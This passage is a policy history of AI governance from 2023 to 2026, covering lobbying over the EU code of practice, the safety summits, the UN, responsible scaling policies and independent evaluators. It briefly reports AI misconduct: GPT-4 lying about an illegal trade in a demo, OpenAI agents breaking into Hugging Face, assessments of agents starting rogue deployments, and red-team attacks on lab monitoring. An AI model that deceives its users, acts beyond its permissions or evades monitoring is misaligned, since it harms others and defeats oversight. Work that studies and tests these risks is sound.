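*European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000, including academics, developers, safety experts, governments and civil society groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, says that more than 1,000 expressed interest but that nearly 400 organizations were involved. Both counts could be right if many organizations sent several people.

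#### Separate sessions for model providers

Model providers also got their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made up nearly half the invitation list. The other 350 or so organizations couldn't attend and, according to people involved, didn't receive the minutes the AI Office had promised.

In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups asked for their own workshop but didn't get one until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them.

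Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the general meetings, which had hundreds of participants, but developers could also question the chairs in small workshops, so they had little need for a majority in the larger meetings. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the act didn't require the Commission to include civil society.

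The investigation also found that the three consultancies helping the AI Office had ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the consultants changed the text.

Near the end, Nemitz, a retired Commission official, and Oueslati, of the nonprofit The Future Society, complained that leading US companies had received exclusive access to the latest draft. They thought some officials were judging the code's success by whether companies signed it, which let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant quoted by the investigators feared the code would be "a joke" without the companies.

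Unlike the companies, outside organizations could not threaten to withhold their signatures, because nobody needed them. That threat was one of the clearest advantages that building frontier models gave anyone in Brussels, though its force depended partly on the Commission's choices. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could adopt the code whether or not the companies signed. The US government added to the companies' pressure. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code.

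#### Requests and results

Some requests in the leaked lobby papers can be compared with later drafts and the final code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025.

| Provision | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft wanted them to be optional | Optional in the third draft; not among the risks that every signatory must assess in the final safety chapter |
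| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | Google and Microsoft objected to proving compliance | Weakened in the third draft to "reasonable efforts" to get information |
| Ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright | Companies objected to the copyright measures in general | Weakened in the third draft to "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output |
| Independent evaluation of the riskiest models | Companies resisted, though less than on copyright | Kept in the final safety chapter, with exceptions |

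Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their request on discrimination, and the next draft made the change they requested. This is close to the best evidence of influence that documents alone can provide, although the chairs could have reached the same view for other reasons. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft also dropped numerical performance indicators and tightened reporting duties instead.

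AI safety organizations did better than rights groups and authors. The final safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are close to the dangers safety researchers had long emphasized. The chapter also calls for independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act itself had not required outside testing, and California had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53.

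Bengio and the other chairs probably deserve much of the credit for this, since they drafted the text. Industry's focus on copyright also helped. A nonprofit representative told the investigators that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Several labs also already assessed weapons or cyber risks under their own safety frameworks. The papers came from Google, Microsoft and Meta, so they don't show whether Anthropic used the provider workshops to ask for stronger or weaker safety requirements.

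#### Who signed

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that, a day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not yet said whether they would sign. Google later signed, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as it had been threatening to do since February, months before the text was final. The threat of not signing was thus strongest while the code was still a draft, since most companies chose to sign the final version as the simpler way to comply.

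### Enforcement up to late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Industry pressed for the rules to be delayed. On the day the Commission published the code, Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk, in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, urged it not to give in. Caroli had advised one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, and Uuk ran EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. They argued that the rules reflected "what many companies already do". That was a good reason not to postpone the rules, but it also suggests that they required limited change from the more careful labs.

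The EU kept the start date for model developers' obligations but dropped or delayed other parts of its plans. The Commission abandoned a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, on which the institute had also published recommendations. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, then postponed the act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals for that package with the companies' lobbying positions and attributes the proposals to the companies' influence. Such a comparison, a method known as preference attainment, cannot show whether lobbying caused the match, and the Commission had made deregulation its own policy, partly to help European business compete.

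Technical standards give companies another chance to shape what the act requires. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society holds only 9% of the seats on the European committee writing these standards.

On September 1, 2026, the newsletter in which Jones had welcomed Parliament's draft ran the headline "EU enforces the AI Act". The headline may refer only to the Commission's new powers, which had taken effect a month earlier, and not to any fine or forced change to a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

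## Summits and international scientific reports

AI summits move faster than EU legislation, but their agreements are not binding. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Summits exert influence mainly by putting a subject in front of heads of government, and the host largely chooses the subject. Britain, the first host, chose the dangers of the most advanced AI, which its own policy had largely left aside until a few months earlier.

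### How extinction risk reached the British government

In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a government paper of July 2022 asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. The position then changed within about three months.

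| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government promises a "pro-innovation" approach; the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| April | The government sets up an AI taskforce with £100 million |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google and warns of AI's dangers |
| May 19 | The press notices a harder tone from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak |
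| May 24 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by scientists and by all three lab chiefs |
| June | Sunak announces the summit |

The National (2023) reported Sunak's harder tone five days before the May 24 meeting, citing Hinton and the pause letter as background, so the meeting cannot have started the change. The lab chiefs also do not seem to have pressed the subject on him. According to Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the talk was about economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

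The dates in that account seem inconsistent, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or Time's two sources may have merged separate conversations. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) does confirm that "existential threats" were discussed.

Lab chiefs may still have contributed to the change in tone earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). If he did so before mid-May, a frontier lab helped cause the change.

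Scientists and nonprofits probably raised the alarm, with ChatGPT having made ministers ready to listen and the lab chiefs' signatures making the alarm hard to dismiss. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," Sunak told a London conference in June, a description that fits both Hinton and Altman. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This supports the view that the idea was important, regardless of who brought it to Downing Street.

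The lab chiefs also promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, which no nonprofit could offer. When officials later asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the companies refused. The government dropped the request because officials decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more.

Getting extinction onto the agenda did not lead to regulation. The day after the statement appeared, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". Two years later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that a new government had promised to regulate frontier development but had not yet done so.

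### Bletchley's guests and its declaration

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 governments and organizations as guests at the Bletchley summit. Academia and civil society account for 46 (38%), industry for 40 (33%), governments for 27 (23%) and international bodies for 7 (6%). Six of the industry entries belong to frontier labs: Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. At least as many entries from academia and civil society work mainly on severe AI risks or the governance of advanced AI, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and GovAI.

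The categories are unreliable, though. Officials listed Apollo Research, then a nonprofit project, under industry. Their civil society list included Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that builds models, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder. That agency's chair, Matt Clifford, was also the prime minister's representative for the summit and vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board, according to the UK government.

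A list of organizations also can't show who spoke or for how long. Sunak held the second day's talks with a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. The government released the Bletchley Declaration as the summit opened, so any influence on the text had to come beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* page, which summarizes the consultations before the summit, says that outside groups' views had "helped shape the conversation". Hosts usually say something like this, and the statement doesn't identify any sentence that anyone changed.

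Some outsiders had said in advance what would satisfy them, which allows a rough test of preference attainment. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risk, set out three possible outcomes:

- **Insufficient:** governments endorse voluntary measures that don't address extinction.
- **Adequate:** they acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk. They agree in principle to limit the scaling of models, to require proof of safety and to build an international regime.
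- **Excellent:** they agree on concrete measures.

The declaration was inadequate. Its signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction or agree to any limits on scaling. Still, Britain had persuaded both the United States and China to sign a text on AI safety, which no government had done before on this scale.

Other outside organizations wanted a different summit. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* reported that, in the weeks before it, critics complained of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus". More than 100 groups and individuals, including trade unions, told Sunak that he was neglecting harms people already suffered and leaving out those who suffered them. The declaration nevertheless has a passage on human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, quoted in *After the Summit* (2023). A text meant to win 28 governments'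 signatures can include terms that most groups use, so finding a group's preferred terms in it is weak evidence that the group was influential.

The demonstrations that the taskforce used to open the summit are better evidence of what an outsider could contribute. In one, Apollo Research, which had not built GPT-4, showed the model making an illegal trade on inside information in a trading simulation and then lying about it. The governments also agreed to set up an expert panel, and the companies agreed to let governments test models before release, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that promise light on detail.

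### Why safety lost ground by Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders' declaration already gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. Safety groups still had reason to be pleased, because 16 companies made safety commitments there and more governments announced institutes to test models. China sent officials but didn't join the ministers' statement.

France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement covered access, jobs, energy use and the public interest, and gave little space to the catastrophic risks that had been the focus at Bletchley. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety.

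The researchers and nonprofits were still active. Bengio and his colleagues published the first full edition of their international safety report twelve days before the summit. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell spoke at a safety conference in Paris the week of the summit. If the researchers and nonprofits were about as active as before, their activity can't explain why the result was so different.

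Changes in governments explain more. France wanted a national champion, as it had when it fought for Mistral during the AI Act negotiations, and Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit. But the British turn came earlier, after Labour won the election in July 2024. *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was already asking that year whether Bletchley had been only "a brief moment" of leadership on safety. The mood in Washington may have reinforced the British change, but Trump's return did not start it.

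Running a frontier lab didn't help safety advocates either. Dario Amodei attended the Paris summit and afterward called it a missed opportunity. Hassabis, who had discussed existential threats with Sunak, adapted to the new mood and told Keir Starmer's cabinet that AI was a solution for government and not a problem, the New Statesman reported. Both men had access under either kind of host, but what they could achieve depended on what the host wanted to hear, much as it did for the academics.

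Another possible explanation is that the argument itself had weakened. Two years had passed since ChatGPT's release without a catastrophe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model that made rivalry look more urgent than caution. Politicians in any country might have lost interest under those conditions, regardless of who was lobbying them.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had spoken against excessive regulation. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so it would be a mistake to count Britain's refusal as a vote against safety.

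India, which hosted the February 2026 summit, assigned one of seven working groups to safety and most of the others to subjects such as skills, inclusion and access to computing power. The United States and China both backed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitment on frontier risks. The New Delhi summit included a large public exhibition and the Paris summit had over a thousand participants, so the share of guests from labs or nonprofits would mean much less at either than at Bletchley. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) described a deliberately small invitation list for Bletchley.

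### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Bengio, with a secretariat in the British government, according to Gill in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Its mandate is to summarize the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The report does not recommend policies.

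Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* compared the planned panel with the UN's climate change panel, but the two work differently. Government delegates approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line. In Bengio's project, about 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the independent experts decide what to publish. This gives the experts more freedom, but it also gives governments less reason to feel bound by conclusions they never approved.

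About 75 experts contributed to the interim report and about 100 to each full edition. The interim report's writing group included a researcher from the Center for AI Safety; Stephen Casper, who has argued against waiting for strong evidence before regulating; and Deborah Raji, who had criticized Open Philanthropy's network in Washington. The people who controlled the wording were therefore from outside the companies and did not all share the same views. Companies could comment, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first full edition, as did civil society groups. The labs also had a less obvious advantage, because the reports depended on what companies chose to publish for many test results.

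It is much easier to find officials citing the report than acting on it. The most promising example of action is the EU's Code of Practice, whose list of risks closely resembles the report's. But Bengio helped lead work on both documents, so the resemblance could come from him and from research that both groups of experts already knew, rather than from officials using the report.

Governments have kept commissioning new editions of the International AI Safety Report, which suggests they find it useful or at least don't object to it. The hardest test of its influence so far was the Paris summit in February 2025. Leaders had a new edition that their own governments had requested, yet they agreed on a statement that largely passed over its main subject, the risks of advanced AI. A memo showing that officials changed a draft rule or a testing budget after reading a particular chapter would be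 stronger evidence that governments use the report.

### The United Nations

The UN Security Council has invited academics and company representatives to its main meetings on AI about equally often. The table lists the best-known outside speakers.

| Meeting | Chaired by | From companies | From academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Zeng Yi |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta) | Fei-Fei Li |
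| September 2025 | South Korea | — | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi |
| September 2026 | France | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Yoshua Bengio |

CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists no lab chief among the briefers at the Council's 2025 debate. Choi had also worked on the interim safety report.

That same week, three research and advocacy organizations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and some employees of frontier labs, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related demand, telling the Council that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest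 with humans", according to the United Nations. He had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, so his position did not come from the new appeal. Michael Kratsios, representing the White House, told the Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

The UN General Assembly had meanwhile created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments. Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House called this "a symbolic triumph" in Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Bengio became one of the panel's two co-chairs. The panel called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reported.

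Altman and Amodei spoke to the Council on September 23, 2026. Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. Such an agreement would amount to a red line, and academics and nonprofits had called for red lines a year earlier. Bengio told the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent".

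Britain and France responded warmly, but they had already wanted international rules. Kratsios again opposed a global regulator, even though two leading American AI companies were now asking for international standards at the same meeting. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States can veto any binding Council resolution, so the labs' advocacy had no more visible effect there than the academics' had.

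Washington and Beijing were already discussing one item on Amodei's list, a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, before he spoke, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His speech therefore can't have started those talks. The labs had another way to reach both leaders, as Altman attended a White House dinner for technology executives with Trump and Xi Jinping on September 24.

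## Safety frameworks, independent testing and technical standards

Frontier safety frameworks are a rare case of a summit promise that became law. They began as a nonprofit's proposal in 2023 and are now part of the EU's Code of Practice and of laws in California and New York.

### From a nonprofit's proposal to a lab's policy

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea in September 2023, when METR still went by the name ARC Evals. A developer would say in advance how capable a model its current safeguards could handle. Beyond that point, it would stop deploying or scaling up models until the safeguards improved. METR listed five components:

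- **Limits:** test results that would show it is unsafe to continue.
- **Protections:** the safeguards needed up to that point.
- **Evaluation:** procedures for catching warning signs early.
- **Response:** readiness to pause if the safeguards fall behind.
- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

METR thought a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be safe to build only if its developer had security strong enough to stop thieves from copying it. Releasing it would also require monitoring and restrictions on use. A developer that couldn't secure the model would have to hold off on building more models with the same ability.

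METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because a lab would stop only if tests found danger. It expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and a month later it edited the page to clarify that it did not see them as a substitute for regulation.

The idea came from people outside the labs who had ties to them. METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, for help with the framing. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies at the time wanted to look responsible, and that he and METR tried to design something beneficial that companies might adopt. The labs' preferences therefore shaped the proposal before any lab had adopted it.

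Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. But Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he and METR developed the idea and pitched it in 2023, and METR wrote on its page that it had already been consulting several parties. The page also cites a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, both of which discussed responsible scaling when at most one lab had a policy.

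### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI's appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The summit may be as good an explanation for Google DeepMind's framework as Anthropic's example.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Governments were better placed to recruit these companies than METR, which would probably have struggled to persuade each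 one separately.

Some companies didn't keep the promise. Two days before the Paris summit, METR published a list of eight companies with frontier safety policies, all of them Seoul signatories. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis from early 2026, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Even if all 12 signed at Seoul, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had no such framework.

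The policies had some effect on labs before any law mentioned them. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's security team got more staff after saying it couldn't meet the new policy without them. He also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He helped invent these policies, so he has a reason to think they work, but he is just as specific about what went wrong. For instance, he worries that a focus on preventing the theft of models led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security.

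The laws adopted the framework but left out much of what METR wanted in it. Karnofsky thinks no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In policy discussions, he found that officials cared enormously about which practices were feasible without slowing the industry, and he concluded that a law can much more easily require what developers already do.

The contrast between California's vetoed SB 1047 and the milder SB 53 supports his argument. At least one lab's cooperation was therefore probably necessary, because METR could design a policy but couldn't show that a company could follow it and stay competitive.

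The first adopter may not have needed to be a lab founded by people worried about safety. OpenAI followed within three months, and another company that wanted to seem responsible might have gone first, though it might also have written a weaker policy for everyone else to copy.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it released a new version without that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

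The table compares METR's five components with the new policy, as Williams and Freund describe it.

| METR's component | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits | Kept, but with safeguards specified only for the next level of capability, not two levels ahead |
| Protections | Existing safeguards kept; security against theft by governments is now a recommendation to the whole industry |
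| Evaluation | Kept, with a published Risk Report every three to six months |
| Response | Pledge to pause removed |
| Accountability | Public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and outside review of some Risk Reports |

The pledge had always been conditional. METR had advised labs to reserve the right to keep scaling if others were racing ahead. A lab would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its staff, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency. The second version, dated October 2024 in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

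Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception later, but Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the pledge was already distorting the company's judgment. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and once Anthropic admitted that they had, it would have had to make a costly pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

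His other argument is about evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A lab in that position has little evidence with which to alarm a government, which counts against Anthropic's 2023 plan to discover dangers at the frontier and warn the world. Claude Mythos did get the White House's attention two months after the rewrite, perhaps because people are willing to have a model demonstrate a software vulnerability but not a biological weapon.

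Critics felt that Anthropic had misled them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The impression may also have affected policy, since a legislator who believed in 2024 that labs would stop on their own had less reason to give the state power to stop them.

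The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul, although these allowed companies to revise their approach if they published their reasons, as Anthropic did. Anthropic had no obvious reason under state law to keep the pledge, because state laws let developers choose their own thresholds and Anthropic complies with them through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

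Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still fear that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return. METR had helped invent the policy, but its influence was limited here too, because it could not stop a company from rewriting the policy.

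### What evaluators produce and who uses it

Independent testing gives outside organizations another way to influence policy, because officials and labs may act on a finding even when nobody has asked for a new law. The table gives examples of METR's work in 2026, taken from updates on its website.

| Work | Example | What METR needs from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | GPT-5.6 Sol (June), Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Early access to the model |
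| Reviewing a lab's own risk report | Anthropic's February and August reports | The unredacted or nearly unredacted report |
| Attacking a lab's internal monitoring | Anthropic (March), OpenAI (October) | Several weeks of access to its systems |
| Assessing several labs together | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | Internal models and confidential information |

Both attacks on monitoring systems lasted three weeks and revealed vulnerabilities the companies had not known about. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, supplied one of the two people who tested OpenAI's system.

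The labs are the first to use this work. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automated research. It published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated. This gives METR influence over what a lab tells the public about danger, though not necessarily over what the lab does.

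Governments use evaluators too. METR, which has not trained a frontier model, has worked with British and European officials and, according to its *Featured Research*, belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

METR is limited more by whether AI labs let it look inside than by money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

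### Access by consent

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

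The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact confidential information, and any company could withdraw before approving what METR might disclose, in which case METR would not reveal the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Such an arrangement can also make the industry look safer than it is, since the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave.

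METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations affected the work. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it couldn't solidly defend the claim and the claim wasn't particularly relevant to the main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

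#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The update linked the decision to Amodei's promise and the White House accord.

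Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

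Few evaluators get terms this good. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
3. They also get employee-like access.

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. The prospect of more access gives SecureBio a reason to do good work, and perhaps also to avoid offending the company.

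Outside pressure may have improved the terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms met at least part of that proposal. But the two sides had been negotiating for some time, and a person familiar with the talks said only that Anthropic had recently become more open.

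Even evaluators with access can publish their reviews after newer models have been released. On November 5, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested that model before release, but a legislator who waited for the full review would have been reading about older systems.

Outside organizations can test a publicly available model, or check a company's published claims against each other, without the company's consent. They now need that consent to study unreleased models. A law that requires audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, could oblige companies to allow some of this work.

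### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About two weeks later, METR published a description of what outside investigators of such an incident should ask, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. On August 26, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI and Redwood Research released reports the same day.

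METR lists its investigation as a partnership. It could hardly have examined the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's records, so this was another case where outside work depended on the lab's consent. OpenAI couldn't have kept the break-in itself entirely private, because the victim was another company. A similar failure that stayed within a lab might never reach an evaluator.

After the reports came out, six companies promised in the White House accord on September 29 to use outside auditors. The next day, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident, similar patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future ones. In October, METR and Redwood published the results of their attack on OpenAI's monitoring system.

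None of this shows that the reports caused the promises. A break-in by AI agents at a well-known company would probably have led to hearings even without the reports, and Amodei had called for embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord. The reports' most likely contribution was to give senators an account of the incident that didn't come only from the company responsible. No binding federal rule had followed by early November.

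### Who writes technical standards

A technical standard sets out in detail how to do something that a law or contract describes only in general terms. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage those systems' risks, and a standard specifies what adequate risk management involves.

The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the act. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which nominate experts to the working groups of a joint committee called JTC 21. The working groups draft the text and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then comment and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following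 it meets the matching requirement.

Companies don't vote on the committee, but they employ many of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society held 9% of the seats, though a seat count doesn't show who wrote which clause. The small share is unsurprising given the cost of taking part. Many national bodies charge for membership, and experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. An expert who gives one day a week for three years spends about 150 working days on the committee. A company can treat that time as part of preparing to comply with the law, but a nonprofit has to find a donor to fund it.

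This is close to what Culpepper calls quiet politics, in which business does best. But the advantage goes to employers that can spare staff, most of which don't build frontier models. The committee's work also mainly concerns high-risk uses such as hiring. The safety duties of frontier labs depend more on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is easier for outsiders to reach. Its staff write its guidance on AI and publish drafts, and anyone may comment without paying a fee or joining a national delegation. METR commented on two drafts in 2024, one on managing the risks of generative AI and one on preventing the misuse of powerful models. METR also belongs to a consortium that NIST set up to work on AI safety.

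NIST is easier to access, but its guidance has less legal force. The guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, whereas a European standard can determine in practice what compliance means. NIST also answers to the president, who can change its priorities. State laws may give NIST's work more weight, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of national and international standards.

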